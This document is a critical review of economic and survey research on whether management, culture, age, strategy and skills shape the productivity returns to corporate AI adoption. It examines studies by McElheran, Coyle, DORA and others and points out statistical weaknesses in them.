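The 1.33% estimate comes from comparing all factories in the sample, while the 44% applies only to those whose use of AI depended on having the expertise, which McElheran and colleagues put at about 3% of the sample. Few of these factories were highly digitalised or shared a site with their company's headquarters, so they probably had poorer data and less support. Factories that were sure of a gain would have adopted AI anyway, so they do not affect the 44%. Errors in measuring AI use also shrink the 1.33% estimate but not the 44%, which was estimated with an instrumental variable.

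The division also magnifies any flaw in the instrument, because dividing by 0.083 is the same as multiplying by 12. A manager may notice a lack of AI expertise only after thinking seriously about using AI, and managers who do that may run better factories. If their factories were 2% more productive for this reason, the method would turn the difference into a false productivity loss of about 21%.

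McElheran and colleagues checked for such flaws in two groups of factories where the instrument did not predict AI use: those that make small custom orders and those that are their company's only site. If the instrument affects productivity only through AI use, it should be unrelated to productivity in these groups. The productivity differences were small, at about 2% and 1%, but their standard errors were about 3 percentage points, so neither result quite rules out the 6% gap in the full sample. The 44% estimate also has a wide margin of error, from about 13% to 65%.

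The company data give a figure closer to the ordinary estimate. Between 2012 and 2017, a one-unit increase in AI use was associated with a fall in productivity of about 1.9%. This estimate compares each company with its own past and assumes that none used AI in 2012. The evidence for an early loss is therefore much stronger than the evidence for a loss of 44%.

A loss at one factory may also overstate the loss to the company that owns it. McElheran and colleagues estimate that AI use at a company's other sites raised labour productivity at its factories without AI by about 40%. That estimate uses a version of the same instrument, so the same caution applies.

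### Recovery, age and strategy

Among companies that survived from 2017 to 2021, those that used more AI in 2017 grew faster. Each additional unit of AI use went with extra growth over the four years of 0.8 percentage points in employment, 0.5 in sales and 0.3 in sales per worker. This fits the J-curve, but the recovery in productivity was small compared with the earlier fall of 1.9%. The comparison is rough because the two measures of productivity differ. It also leaves out companies that closed, which probably makes the recovery look better than it was.

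Age mattered a great deal. For the first period, the estimated effect of one unit of AI on productivity, in log points, is

0.0790 − 0.0307 × ln(age of company)

The table applies this equation, and the corresponding one for later growth, to companies of four ages.

| Age in years | Effect on productivity, 2012–2017 | Extra growth in sales per worker, 2017–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | +3.0% | 1.1 points |
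| 13 | 0.0% | 0.7 points |
| 25 | −2.0% | 0.3 points |
| 50 | −4.0% | 0.0 points |

By this estimate, companies younger than about 13 years gained from the start, while the oldest lost the most and recovered the least. McElheran and colleagues also report growth of about 2% for younger businesses. That figure is the coefficient on AI when the logarithm of age is zero, so it applies to a one-year-old company. The panel starts in 2012, so hardly any of its companies can have been one year old in 2017.

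Age is a moderator here, because the researchers estimated an interaction and took performance from official records. But age is probably a proxy for other factors. Older companies have more experience with their existing methods, and much of that experience may be of little use with AI. Managers might be able to change the underlying factors that put older companies at a disadvantage.

The loss also varied with strategy. A survey asked companies to rate the importance of 14 business strategies, and McElheran and colleagues combined the answers into three scores. At a company with average scores, a one-unit increase in AI was associated with a fall in productivity of about 2.4%. At a company one unit higher on the score for new products and new markets, the fall was about 1.0%. Emphasising low costs or quality made no clear difference.

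This is the closest the American data come to a test of whether an innovation-oriented culture raises the return to AI, and the result is encouraging. But a company can aim for new markets and still punish employees whose ideas fail. The survey also recorded strategy and AI use for the same year, so companies where AI went well may have become more ambitious as a result.

### When AI changes management practices

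McElheran and colleagues write that management practices shape both the uptake of AI and its effects, and they do show a link with uptake. Factories with stronger routines for monitoring and targets used more AI. Those with stronger people management, such as promotion on performance and quick action on poor performers, used slightly less. Bloom and colleagues found the opposite in Europe, where companies with better people management had more computers.

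McElheran and colleagues do not report an interaction between AI use and the management score, so their results do not show whether a well-managed factory loses less from adopting AI than a badly managed one.

According to the instrumental-variable estimates, a one-unit increase in AI lowered the management score by 0.83 standard deviations more at factories over 25 years old than at younger ones. At the older factories, fewer staff knew the production targets, and workers below management reviewed performance indicators less often.

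McElheran and colleagues attribute this to how older factories learn. They cite a car plant where workers wrote problems on whiteboards and managers used the notes to improve production for everyone. An AI system can displace this kind of routine and the people who kept it going. Employment and wages also fell more at older factories that used AI.

To estimate how much this lowers productivity, McElheran and colleagues multiplied the 0.83 by 0.477, the effect of management practices estimated from the experiment at Indian textile companies. The result is a loss of 32%. They put the total loss at older factories at 68% and conclude that dropping management practices explains roughly half of it.

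But percentage losses do not add up this way. A factory that loses 32% of its productivity and then 53% of what remains has lost 68% in total. The management loss accounts for 32 of those 68 points if it comes first, but only 15 if it comes second. In log points, where the order makes no difference, its share is about 35%, so "about a third" would be a better summary than "half".

The estimate of a third is itself uncertain. McElheran and colleagues compared the management scores of different factories in the 2021 survey, so they inferred that older factories dropped practices but did not observe it. Their notes list the management score among the controls in the regression that produced the 68%. If that is right, the 68% already excludes losses that came through management, and the 32% would be an additional loss. They call the paper preliminary, and a later version may settle this.

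If adopting AI can change management practices, researchers who test whether those practices alter the returns to AI need to measure them before adoption. Suppose that 100 well-managed and 100 badly managed factories all adopt AI, and that each badly managed one gains 2. Half of the well-managed factories keep their practices and gain 6 each, while the other half drop them and lose 10 each. The table shows what a researcher would find using management scores from before adoption, and using scores from after it.

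| When the researcher measures management | Average gain, well managed | Average gain, badly managed | Apparent interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adoption | −2 | +2 | −4 |
| After adoption | +6 | −2 | +8 |

With the later scores, the factories that dropped their practices count as badly managed, so good management appears to protect against losses. Well-managed factories do worse on average when the earlier scores are used. Both rows are accurate, but a manager who wants to know how factories like theirs fared after adopting AI needs the earlier scores. The example also suggests deciding, before installing AI, which existing routines the factory must keep.

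### Management scores and AI adoption in Britain

Coyle and colleagues avoided this timing problem by using management scores from 2020 and data on AI use from 2023. Their main sample has 1,292 British companies. About a third used AI, and the rest said that it was applicable to them but that they had neither used nor tested it.

Companies with a management score 0.1 higher in 2020 were 2.6 percentage points more likely to use AI in 2023, after adjusting for size, industry, age, region and labour productivity. In a separate analysis of 881 companies, those with higher scores were also more likely to plan to adopt AI in 2024. But the link is weak. AI users averaged 0.61 and non-users 0.59, and all the variables together explained only about 2% of the variation in adoption.

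Of the four parts of the score, key performance indicators had the largest coefficient (0.219), followed by targets (0.165). Continuous improvement and employment practices had smaller coefficients that were not significant. Coyle and colleagues suspected that indicators might only reflect how much a company uses data, so they added a measure of how many kinds of data analysis it performed. The result for targets held, but the coefficient for indicators fell to 0.137 and was no longer significant, although they report that their results still hold. The added measure dates from 2023, so it may partly reflect AI use and make indicators look less important than they were.

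Coyle and colleagues also mention a less comfortable explanation for these results, that companies which already watch their staff closely may want AI for more surveillance. Monitoring would then predict adoption while making workers less willing to trust the tools.

Two other results on innovation point in different directions. Among 574 companies with several sites, those where only headquarters could decide on new products were 5.6 percentage points less likely to use AI. Coyle and colleagues note that local control over products may reflect an innovative culture, or simply a more varied business. But AI users were less likely than non-users to do research and development (41% against 46% in 2021).

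### Is AI different from other technologies?

Coyle and colleagues conclude that management practices predict AI adoption in a way they do not predict the use of robotics, specialised software or specialised equipment. The table shows how much the chance of using each technology rises when the 2020 score is 0.1 higher. The first column of results leaves out companies that said the technology did not apply to them, and the second counts them as non-users.

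| Technology | Share using it, where it applies | Rise in chance, where it applies | Rise in chance, counting "not applicable" as non-use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 32% | 2.6 points | 2.1 points |
| Cloud computing | 93% | 1.2 points | 3.0 points |
| Robotics | 40% | −0.2 points | 0.7 points |
| Specialised software | 93% | 0.1 points | 3.0 points |
| Specialised equipment | 89% | 0.2 points | 1.6 points |

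Coyle and colleagues set out to test whether the relationship is equally strong for every technology, but they report no formal test of the differences. One can do a rough test with their standard errors by treating the estimates as independent. The estimate for AI differs from each of those for robotics, software and equipment by 2.5 to 2.9 standard errors, so a formal test would probably confirm these differences. The gap between AI and cloud computing is only 1.6 standard errors, which could be chance.

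A formal test would still leave two problems with the comparison between AI and other technologies. First, 93% of companies to which software applies already use it, so better management can hardly raise that figure. Robotics is a fairer comparison because only 40% use it. Second, the contrast depends on which companies are in the sample. If those that answered "not applicable" are counted as non-users, management scores predict the use of cloud computing and software more strongly than they predict the use of AI.

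Half of the companies said that AI did not apply to them. Some were surely right, but a well-run company may find uses for AI where a similar, badly run one sees none. If so, leaving these companies out of the analysis removes part of the effect of management. There is fairly solid evidence that management predicts AI adoption, but only weak evidence that AI differs from other technologies in this respect.

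None of this evidence concerns returns. Well-managed companies may adopt AI because they gain more from it, as the demand test for complementarity assumes, or because they hear about it sooner. Coyle and colleagues say they do not know how effectively the companies use AI, and suggest linking management scores to later productivity. With 1,292 companies, such a study would have only about a 36% chance of detecting an interaction of the median size that Aguinis and colleagues found.

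### Training, software and data in Europe

A working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026), directly examines complements to AI. It uses survey answers and accounts from more than 12,000 non-financial companies in the European Union and the United States, and estimates that adopting AI raised labour productivity in European companies by 4%. Employment did not change in the short run, and workers at companies with AI earned more.

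The researchers matched each European company with similar American ones and used the American adoption rate as an instrument, in place of the European company's own decision to adopt AI. Suppose 30% of the American peers of one group of European companies use AI, and 20% of another group's peers do. If the first group's own adoption rate is also 10 points higher and its productivity is 0.4% higher, the implied effect of adopting AI on productivity is 0.4% / 0.10, or 4%.

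The instrument removes one important source of bias, because an unusually able chief executive in Lyon cannot affect how many companies in Ohio use AI. It does not remove influences that both continents share. If demand for a product rises everywhere, its makers may become more productive and buy more AI at the same time. In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) also found that productivity grew faster in industries with more AI, in both Europe and the United States, but they do not claim that AI caused it.

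The European gain and the American loss conflict less than they appear to. The European researchers attribute the 4% gain to capital deepening, meaning that each worker has more equipment or other capital to work with. That can raise output per worker even if the company uses labour and capital no more efficiently, whereas the American loss of 1.33% is in that efficiency. The samples also differ, since the European one covers services as well as factories.

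The definition of AI may also affect the measured gains. European figures often combine AI with big data analytics. SUERF's *Europe's position in the global AI landscape*, for example, reports that 46% of EU companies used "big data analytics and AI" in 2025. Factories in the earlier American study gained from predictive analytics, so a broad category could show a gain even where AI alone would not.

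*AI adoption, productivity and employment* also reports that companies gain more from adopting AI when they invest in software and data, or in training. This moderating effect is plausible, because a company whose staff know how to check an AI forecast, and whose data are good enough to produce one, should get more from the same system.

But the American instrument affects only which companies adopt AI, not which ones train their staff. Companies that spend more on training may also have better managers, so either the training or the managers could explain the larger gain. Some companies may have started training because they bought AI, which would make training a mediator.

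Company size is another possible explanation. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* finds the largest gains in medium and large companies, which can usually spend more on all these investments. Size may matter less when someone else fits AI into the business, as the platform in Barwick and colleagues' study did for its small sellers.

Training budgets are part of change management but a poor measure of it. A company can pay for many courses and never explain whose job will change, so these results are weak evidence about trust or readiness.

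### AI workers from flat and experimental companies

Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, studied whether companies benefit from where their AI staff used to work. They used about 460 million American job records from 2010 to 2023 and the sales of 3,502 listed companies. For each company, they calculated the average share of AI workers at the employers its AI staff came from. A company that hired three AI workers from an employer with 2% AI staff and one from an employer with 6% would score 3%.

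Doubling this figure was associated with about 0.35% more sales, holding labour, capital and materials constant. The researchers then added two traits of the previous employers: flatness, meaning few levels of hierarchy for the number of staff, and use of the "lean startup" method, which relies on prototypes and quick experiments. They measured use of the method from words in job titles and descriptions. Each trait predicted higher sales when they added it alone, and the AI share was then no longer statistically significant. When they added both, only flatness was significant.

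Wang and colleagues conclude that people who worked with AI in flat, experimental companies bring more useful knowledge to their next employer. If they are right, a company could gain from an innovative culture by hiring people who have worked in one. But their measure of flatness is doubtful. They divide the number of employees by the number of levels, and recognise at most 12 levels. An employer with 120,000 staff on 12 levels scores 10,000, while one with 60 staff on three levels scores 20. Larger employers therefore tend to score as flatter, and the result may mean only that companies benefit from hiring AI staff from very large employers.

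The study also compares companies within industries but does not adjust for each company's permanent advantages. Successful companies may find it easier to recruit from admired employers. Wang and colleagues tried to address this using state laws on non-compete agreements, which restrict moves between employers, and the hiring patterns of related companies. These checks gave results in the same direction as the main ones.

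Even if the results are correct, they do not show that flat or experimental companies get more from AI. The traits describe the previous employers, and the equation includes them as separate terms, with no interaction between AI and the culture of the company using it.

### Culture is still missing

None of these studies measures culture in the sense of shared values and norms. Researchers could do so for thousands of companies by scoring culture from earnings calls, as Li, Mai and their colleagues do, or from employee reviews, as others do. But few published studies combine such a score with AI use and recorded performance.

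A convincing study would measure culture using employee reviews written before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, AI use using job records or software accounts, and performance using financial statements. Earnings calls are a less reliable measure of culture because buying AI can itself change how executives talk on them.

The table sorts the four main studies by the claims they test.

| Study | Organisation predicts adoption | Organisation improves performance by itself | Organisation changes the return to AI |
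|---|---|---|---|
| McElheran and colleagues | Yes, for monitoring and targets; the reverse for people management | Borrows estimates from earlier research | Yes, for age and strategy; not tested for management practices |
| Coyle and colleagues | Yes, for management scores | Not tested | Not tested |
| *AI adoption, productivity and employment* | Not a main question | Not a main question | Yes, for size and for spending on training, software and data |
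| Wang and colleagues | Not tested | Possibly, for the previous employers of AI staff | Not tested for the company using AI |

The American factory results all predate the spread of generative AI, as do nearly all the years that Wang and colleagues studied. Coyle and colleagues measured AI use in 2023, soon after that spread began. The evidence on age and strategy therefore comes from technologies such as machine vision, which may require a factory to rearrange its production line. An accountant can start using a chatbot without reorganising any work, so generative AI may cause a smaller early loss and depend less on the organisation. AI agents that take over whole processes could be more like the factory systems.

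## Questionnaires answered by managers

The studies that most often name culture measure it by asking managers. Typically, a few hundred managers each rate their own company's AI use, culture and performance in one questionnaire. The researchers then use structural equation models to estimate the relationships between the ratings.

### A typical study

For *Reconfiguring Strategic Capabilities in the Digital Era*, Ayoub and Sopuru (2026) surveyed 254 chief executives and other senior managers at American companies that use AI and have at least 50 employees. The managers rated statements on a scale of 1 to 5. Forty-six statements measured AI capability, five data-driven culture and four organisational learning. Others covered performance, including costs, forecasting, profits and sales growth.

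The coefficients are standardised. Ayoub and Sopuru's coefficient of 0.310 between AI capability and performance means that, among companies with the same culture and learning, one that is a standard deviation higher on AI capability tends to be 0.310 standard deviations higher on performance.

They first treat data-driven culture as a mediator between AI capability and performance. AI capability predicts culture (coefficient 0.538), and culture predicts performance (0.252). Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of 0.136. They interpret this as AI encouraging a company to base decisions on data, which improves its performance.

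The survey took place at a single point in time, so the data fit the opposite order just as well. A data-driven culture could lead companies to build up AI, which then improves performance. The link between culture and AI would still be 0.538, and AI's coefficient for performance would still be 0.310, so the indirect effect would be 0.167. In *The Influence of Organizational Culture on AI adoption and Organizational Performance*, Mutale and El-Gayar (2025) use the same statistical method but assume that culture comes first, and report that it increases both AI adoption and performance. Neither order involves moderation, because in both an extra unit of AI improves performance by the same amount whatever the culture.

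Ayoub and Sopuru also test data-driven culture as a moderator and find a small negative interaction of −0.041 (p = 0.026). The coefficient for AI capability is therefore about 0.35 at a company whose culture score is one standard deviation below average, and about 0.27 at one standard deviation above. Ayoub and Sopuru suggest that managers who rely too heavily on data may become overloaded with information, or hesitate to act until the data are complete.

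They describe this as a threshold beyond which a data-driven culture becomes a constraint. But the interaction in their model is linear, so the AI coefficient falls just as fast between low and average culture scores as between average and high ones. They would have needed a squared term or separate estimates for different levels of culture to find a threshold. Culture's own coefficient is also much larger than the interaction coefficient, so at any realistic level of AI capability, the model predicts better performance for companies with a more data-driven culture. The result therefore gives managers no reason to make their culture less data-driven.

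The mediation result also weakens the moderation result, because it implies that AI had already changed the culture scores by the time managers gave them. The AI capability score also includes coordination between departments, capacity for organisational change and willingness to take risks. Ayoub and Sopuru are therefore testing whether one aspect of culture changes the return to a mixture of AI and other aspects of culture.

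### Five tests of moderation

The strongest positive result comes from an older study, Chen, Esperança and Wang's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Firm Performance* (2022), which surveyed 394 Chinese online retailers. It measured innovation culture with three statements, about encouraging innovation, taking risks on new ways of working and having a flexible structure. The coefficient linking reliance on AI for decisions to company performance was 0.569 at average innovation culture, and the interaction between that reliance and innovation culture was 0.203. This implies a coefficient of about 0.37 at companies one standard deviation below the average and 0.77 at those one standard deviation above.

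Almost two-thirds of these companies had ten or fewer employees, so "culture" may mean little more than the owner's attitude. One of the four performance statements was that AI was helping to improve business performance, and one would expect managers who rely on AI to agree with it. Yet reliance on AI correlated about as strongly with agreement with this statement (0.55) as with agreement that the company was not in financial difficulty (0.56). AI may keep small retailers solvent, but a general tendency to agree with favourable statements would produce the same pattern.

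Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence usage, breakthrough innovation, and innovation performance in high-tech enterprises*, studied "not invented here" syndrome, a reluctance to use ideas from outside the company. They expected AI to help most at companies where the syndrome was moderate, because very open companies might be swamped with outside ideas and very closed ones would ignore useful ones. They surveyed 585 managers at high-tech companies in April 2024 and 355 of them again a year later, using AI ratings from the first survey and innovation performance from the second.

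The year's gap between the surveys improves on most of this literature, but the controls Guan and colleagues list do not include innovation performance in the first survey. Companies that were already innovating well may simply have used more AI.

Guan and colleagues report the expected pattern as significant, with p-values of 0.040 and 0.032 for its two parts. But those values are one-sided, while the paper uses two-sided values for its other interactions. The usual two-sided values would be about 0.08 and 0.06, and both 95% confidence intervals include zero. They also found the reverse pattern for the return to breakthrough innovations, which was highest when reluctance was either low or high. A company that uses AI to develop breakthrough products would therefore get contradictory advice.

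Two other studies found no moderation. Alsharah (2025), in *Innovative horizons*, surveyed 309 people, mostly in the United States, Britain and Canada, and measured many of the same traits that Chen and colleagues did. Innovation culture did not significantly change the relationship between a company's AI skills and its creativity. Alsharah suggests that AI skills may be enough to support creativity whatever the culture. Chen and colleagues found moderation for performance, but Alsharah tested it only for creativity, so this is not quite a failed replication.

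*AI-Driven Competitive Advantage* covers 496 key account managers, who look after a company's most important customers, at companies in the Indian car industry that used AI. Culture did not change the relationship between AI adoption and either performance or competitive advantage. The researchers chose 26 companies and asked the people they contacted to pass the questionnaire on to at least 15 others. Many respondents may therefore share an employer, in which case the study compares far fewer than 496 cultures.

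The table compares the five tests. Guan and colleagues report f², the measure of interaction size that Aguinis and colleagues used. The other f² values are rough estimates from each test's statistic and sample size.

| Study | Trait tested | Relationship it might change | Interaction | f² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Innovation culture | AI-driven decisions and performance | 0.203 (p < 0.001) | 0.06 |
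| Ayoub and Sopuru | Data-driven culture | AI capability and performance | −0.041 (p = 0.026) | 0.02 |
| Guan and colleagues | Reluctance to use outside ideas | AI use and innovation performance | Strongest at moderate levels (two-sided p = 0.08 and 0.06) | 0.015 |
| Alsharah | Innovation culture | AI skills and creativity | −0.043 (p = 0.42) | 0.002 |
| *AI-Driven Competitive Advantage* | Organisational culture | AI adoption and performance | −0.01 (p = 0.72) | below 0.001 |

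These studies measure different traits, so the results do not strictly contradict each other. An innovative culture could raise the return to AI while a data-driven one lowers it slightly. But only Chen and colleagues provide strong statistical evidence that any kind of culture raises the return, and they studied very small companies in one industry.

Other studies find that organisational conditions moderate effects on outcomes other than the returns to AI. *Beyond the hype* (2026) reports that an organisation's capacity for change moderates the roles of complexity and staff skills in adopting generative AI. *When artificial intelligence becomes a job resource* finds that AI adoption is related to employees' psychological capital (roughly, their confidence, hope and resilience) only where they think their employer handles mistakes well. Even there the relationship is weak, and psychological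 capital is at most a step towards better performance.

### Matching AI to employees' skills

An interaction term shows whether the gain from AI rises with employees' skills. Some researchers ask a different question, which is whether a company does best when its use of AI matches its employees' skills. They use response-surface analysis, which starts from the regression

P = b₀ + b₁X + b₂Y + b₃X² + b₄XY + b₅Y²

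P is performance. X is AI adoption and Y is employees' AI skills, both measured on the same scale with zero as the average. An ordinary interaction model leaves out the two squared terms. The full equation describes a surface whose height is performance at each combination of AI adoption and skills.

Researchers then examine the surface along two lines. Along the line where X equals Y, AI and skills match, and the slope at the centre, b₁ + b₂, shows whether companies do better when both are higher. Along the line where Y equals −X, one rises as the other falls, and the curvature is b₃ − b₄ + b₅. If the curvature is negative, performance tends to fall as the mismatch grows in either direction.

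The table compares two invented cases. In the first, AI and skills are complements, and P = 100 + 3X + 3Y + 2XY. In the second, a mismatch between the two lowers P, and P = 100 + 3X + 3Y − (X − Y)². "High skills" means that Y is 2.

| AI adoption, X | Complements, average skills | Complements, high skills | Costly mismatch, average skills | Costly mismatch, high skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 106 | 100 | 102 |
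| 1 | 103 | 113 | 102 | 108 |
| 2 | 106 | 120 | 102 | 112 |
| 3 | 109 | 127 | 100 | 114 |

In both cases, raising AI adoption from 0 to 3 brings 12 more points at the company with high skills than at the one with average skills. But the advice for the average company differs. If AI and skills are simply complements, it should go all the way to 3, which gains it 9 points. If a mismatch between them does harm, it should stop at about 1.5, because going to 3 would cancel the whole gain.

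*How organizational AI adoption and employee AI skills fit* (2025) applies this method to 236 firms. Performance was higher when AI adoption and employees' AI skills were both high and matched. This is weak evidence that matching matters, since firms high on both would also do best if adoption and skills each helped separately. Mismatched firms provide the real test, and their results were "more complex". The study also reports that collaboration between employees and AI was a mediator, and that trust in AI moderated this indirect effect. Trust in AI may have little to do with trust in management.

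Researchers could also use the method to study culture, for example to test whether a company needs more tolerance of failure as its use of AI becomes more experimental. But the method requires estimating two squared terms as well as an interaction, which is a lot for a sample of 236 firms.

### Are the effects plausible?

Ayoub and Sopuru calculated that they needed at least 176 companies, assuming an f² of 0.10. That is 50 times the median interaction effect that Aguinis and colleagues found. A sample of this size would usually miss an effect as small as the median. The f² of 0.06 in Chen and colleagues' study is about 30 times the median. Culture may matter that much to small online retailers, but it would be unwise to expect the same elsewhere without a replication.

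The models also explain a surprising amount of the variation in performance. Ayoub and Sopuru report that AI capability, culture and learning account for about 81% of it (R² = 0.806). They defend this figure by citing another study of AI capability with an R² of 0.797, and argue that high figures are normal when capabilities and outcomes are closely connected. They also concede that data-driven culture and managers' perceptions of performance may overlap, and that some common-method bias may remain.

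Their figures have a more basic problem. When a standardised outcome has a single predictor, R² is the square of the coefficient. AI capability is the only predictor of culture in the model they describe, so R² for culture should be 0.538², or about 0.29, but they report 0.755. The same kind of calculation gives about 0.41 for performance, not 0.806. Unless the model had other predictors that they do not mention, some of the published figures must be wrong. This matters for the interaction of −0.041 because the significance of such a small estimate depends on how much variation the model leaves unexplained.

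*Measuring AI Leadership* (2026), which tests a questionnaire about leadership and AI, reports much lower figures. Models repeatedly fitted to four-fifths of the sample predicted only 3% to 9% of the variation in the remaining fifth's answers about organisational growth. Ayoub and Sopuru did a similar check and predicted 30% to 47% of the variation in answers to individual performance questions, so their model is not merely fitting noise. But all the managers answered the same questionnaire, so a shared habit of giving favourable answers would improve the predictions as much as a real effect of AI would.

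It is also unclear how well some respondents know their companies. Guan and colleagues recruited managers through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. They checked companies' details in a pilot, but people posing as managers remain a risk in paid surveys. Of the people Alsharah surveyed, 59% were aged 25 to 30, and the published description of the sample does not give their positions.

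### Null results and meta-analyses

Researchers publish null results, but usually as one hypothesis among many. *AI-Driven Competitive Advantage* tested culture as a moderator of eight relationships. Its abstract mentions only the one that culture significantly moderated, between agreeable personalities and AI adoption. Alsharah's abstract describes the moderating role of a changing business environment but omits the null result for innovation culture. Guan and colleagues leave their one unsupported hypothesis out of the abstract. Anyone who searches abstracts will therefore get too favourable an impression of the evidence for moderation, even before accounting for unpublished studies.

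Meta-analyses combine the results of many studies, which could help with small samples. *The strategic use of digital transformation capability* combines 506 estimates from 243 samples to find out when digital capability is most closely related to performance. *How digital transformation shapes firm performance* (2025) combines 783 estimates from 225 studies in 36 countries. It examines whether the relationship varies with the type of digital strategy and with national conditions such as education, the rule of law and acceptance of hierarchy.

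Both cover digital transformation in general, not just AI. Comparing countries also cannot show whether culture matters between companies in the same country, because countries differ in many other ways. A more useful meta-analysis would directly combine the interactions between AI use and company culture, including those that researchers reported only in a table. Any bias in the managers' ratings would still affect its results.

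### What managers can see

None of the five studies in the table measures performance from company accounts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation. The usual defence is that managers know things that no official dataset records. Ayoub and Sopuru chose senior managers because they are directly involved in strategy and in introducing AI. The two also cite a 1984 paper by Dess and Robinson on measuring performance when objective figures are unavailable, as they often are for private companies and single business units.

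Asking managers about AI use is worthwhile because they can report what tax records don't show, such as whether a sales team ignores its new forecasting tool. They can also describe changes that accounts are slow to reflect, such as faster answers to customers. Managers are less reliable on culture, because staff may not tell a chief executive that they are afraid to admit mistakes.

The argument is weakest for performance. Even when accounts are unavailable, researchers can ask for sales and employment figures instead of asking managers how far they agree that the company is doing well. Executives in the four-country survey reported these figures fairly accurately. Bloom and colleagues combined managers' descriptions of people management with performance data from accounts, and a study of AI could combine managers' descriptions of culture with the same kind of data.

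## Surveys of workers: encouragement, clear rules and trust

Workers can report things about AI that their managers may not know, such as whether the rules are clear and how often people accept what a tool produces. One large survey of workers directly tested whether working conditions change the benefits of AI. Another shows how closely workers' use of AI follows their employers' encouragement. In both surveys, workers estimated the benefits themselves.

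### Fifteen candidates and seven interactions

DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) draws on 78 interviews and a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals conducted in June and July 2025. DORA is a research programme that became part of Google Cloud in 2018. About 90% of respondents used AI at work, so the report mostly compares heavier users with lighter ones.

DORA scored people's AI adoption from their answers about how much they relied on AI, how often they turned to it when they had a problem to solve, and how much they trusted its output. It compared people with similar roles and working conditions but different scores. Those with higher scores reported better results on seven of ten outcomes, including their own effectiveness, the quality of their code and their organisation's performance. They also reported more failed releases and unplanned repairs, which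 DORA calls instability. Friction at work and burnout were about the same. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that the improvements were real but not huge.

The researchers used the interviews, expert opinion and earlier research to choose 15 capabilities that might change these relationships. They found what they considered substantial evidence that seven of them interacted with AI adoption.

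| Capability | With more of it, AI adoption went with better | With more of it, AI adoption went with worse |
|---|---|---|
| Clear and communicated stance on AI | Individual effectiveness, organisational performance, friction and (less certainly) speed of delivery | |
| Good, accessible internal data | Organisational performance | |
| AI tools connected to internal data | Individual effectiveness, code quality | |
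| Frequent saving and undoing of changes (version control) | Individual effectiveness, team performance | |
| Working in small batches | Product performance, friction | Individual effectiveness |
| Focus on users | Team performance | |
| Good internal platform (shared tools for developers) | Organisational performance | Friction |

These are tests of moderation, but most of the conditions are technical. Only the stance on AI and the focus on users come close to being cultural, and working in small batches is a routine that managers could require.

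A trial at Adidas, described in the foreword, also concerns technology more than attitudes. Teams that could change their software independently and got quick feedback reported productivity gains of 20% to 30%, while teams whose work depended on a large central system saw little or no benefit. The gains were measured by counts such as the number of code changes, which AI can increase without making the software better.

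### Is a clear stance just a favourable one?

DORA measured a clear stance on AI with four questions:

- how far people feel that their employer expects them to use AI
- how far the employer supports experiments with it
- how clear it is which tools they may use
- how far the company's AI policy applies directly to them

DORA found a large positive link between AI adoption and individual effectiveness where the stance on AI scored highest for clarity, and no substantiated link where it scored lowest. AI made no difference to friction on average, but was associated with less friction where the stance was clear.

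DORA's questions do not support its conclusion that companies can choose whatever stance on AI suits them, as long as they make it clear. The first two questions measure whether the stance favours AI. Suppose employees answer each question on a scale of 1 to 5. A company that clearly forbids AI might score 1, 1, 5 and 5, an average of 3. One that urges everyone to use AI but never explains the rules might score 5, 5, 2 and 2, an average of 3.5, and would be rated as having the clearer stance. To distinguish clarity from encouragement, DORA would need to test the first two questions and the last two as separate moderators.

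The interviews give a better reason to think that clarity matters. One developer's employer had an AI policy that mainly covered client confidentiality. The developer did not know how colleagues and managers would regard using AI and did not want to use it in secret, so they had put off trying it. DORA also points to the opposite risk, that people who do not know the rules will use AI in ways their employer would forbid. Clear rules could therefore reduce AI use in some companies and still improve the results.

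### Small batches and neglected users

A team works in small batches if it changes few lines of code at a time, puts few changes into each release and assigns short tasks. DORA says AI improves individual effectiveness slightly less on such teams. But its graph shows a large increase on teams with very large batches and no substantiated effect on teams with very small ones.

DORA's explanation is that AI makes people feel effective by producing a lot of code quickly, and working in small batches limits this. This is plausible, since smaller changes are easier to review. If it is right, how effective workers feel is a poor guide to what the company gains from AI.

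AI adoption was associated with more friction where internal platforms were better, even though good platforms are meant to make developers' work easier. DORA suggests that a platform may block inappropriate uses of AI, which could make the friction worthwhile. DORA gave both explanations after seeing the results, and in both cases still judged the capability beneficial overall. These interactions are weak tests of DORA's advice, because the opposite results would have supported it even more easily.

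The graph for user focus shows a large decrease in team performance at the lowest scores and a small increase at the highest. DORA warns that AI can harm teams that neglect their users, because those teams may move faster in the wrong direction.

The estimated harm may partly come from the model's assumption that the link between AI adoption and team performance changes in a straight line with user focus. Suppose one standard deviation more AI adoption goes with 0.05 standard deviations better team performance at average user focus, and that this figure rises by 0.05 for each standard deviation of user focus. At two standard deviations below average, the model would then predict harm (0.05 − 0.10 = −0.05), even if very few teams scored that low. Few probably do, because a low score means disagreeing with statements such as that users' experience is their top priority. A separate estimate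 for the lowest-scoring teams would be more convincing than this extrapolation.

### How much weight the DORA results can bear

The respondents reported both the moderators and the outcomes. A developer can judge how long a task takes, but probably knows less about the company's market share or profitability, which are part of DORA's measure of organisational performance. Respondents' beliefs about when AI is beneficial could also bias their answers, as in the surveys of managers.

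The analysis compares individuals, not companies. Two colleagues may disagree about whether their employer has a clear policy, perhaps because only one of them has read it. If the one who read it also gets more from AI, the reason could be that they are more diligent, and a clearer policy would not make their colleague more diligent.

Fifteen capabilities and ten outcomes allow 150 interactions, so some could look substantial by chance. DORA tried to guard against this with a sceptical prior, an assumption built into the statistics that interactions are probably small. For interactions, the prior had a standard deviation of 0.3. DORA also split respondents at random among four versions of the survey, only one of which concentrated on AI capabilities. If about 1,250 people answered the relevant questions, an interaction between standardised scores would have a standard error of about 0.03.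 The prior would then multiply the estimate by

0.3² / (0.3² + 0.03²) = 0.99

and so shrink it by only 1%. For effects as small as most interactions are, this is hardly sceptical.

DORA says in its notes that it does not want to give "false assurances that we understand the underlying causal structure", so it describes its results as comparisons between people. The executive summary is worded less carefully. It calls all seven capabilities "proven to amplify" AI's effect on organisational performance, but only three of the seven did so in the detailed results.

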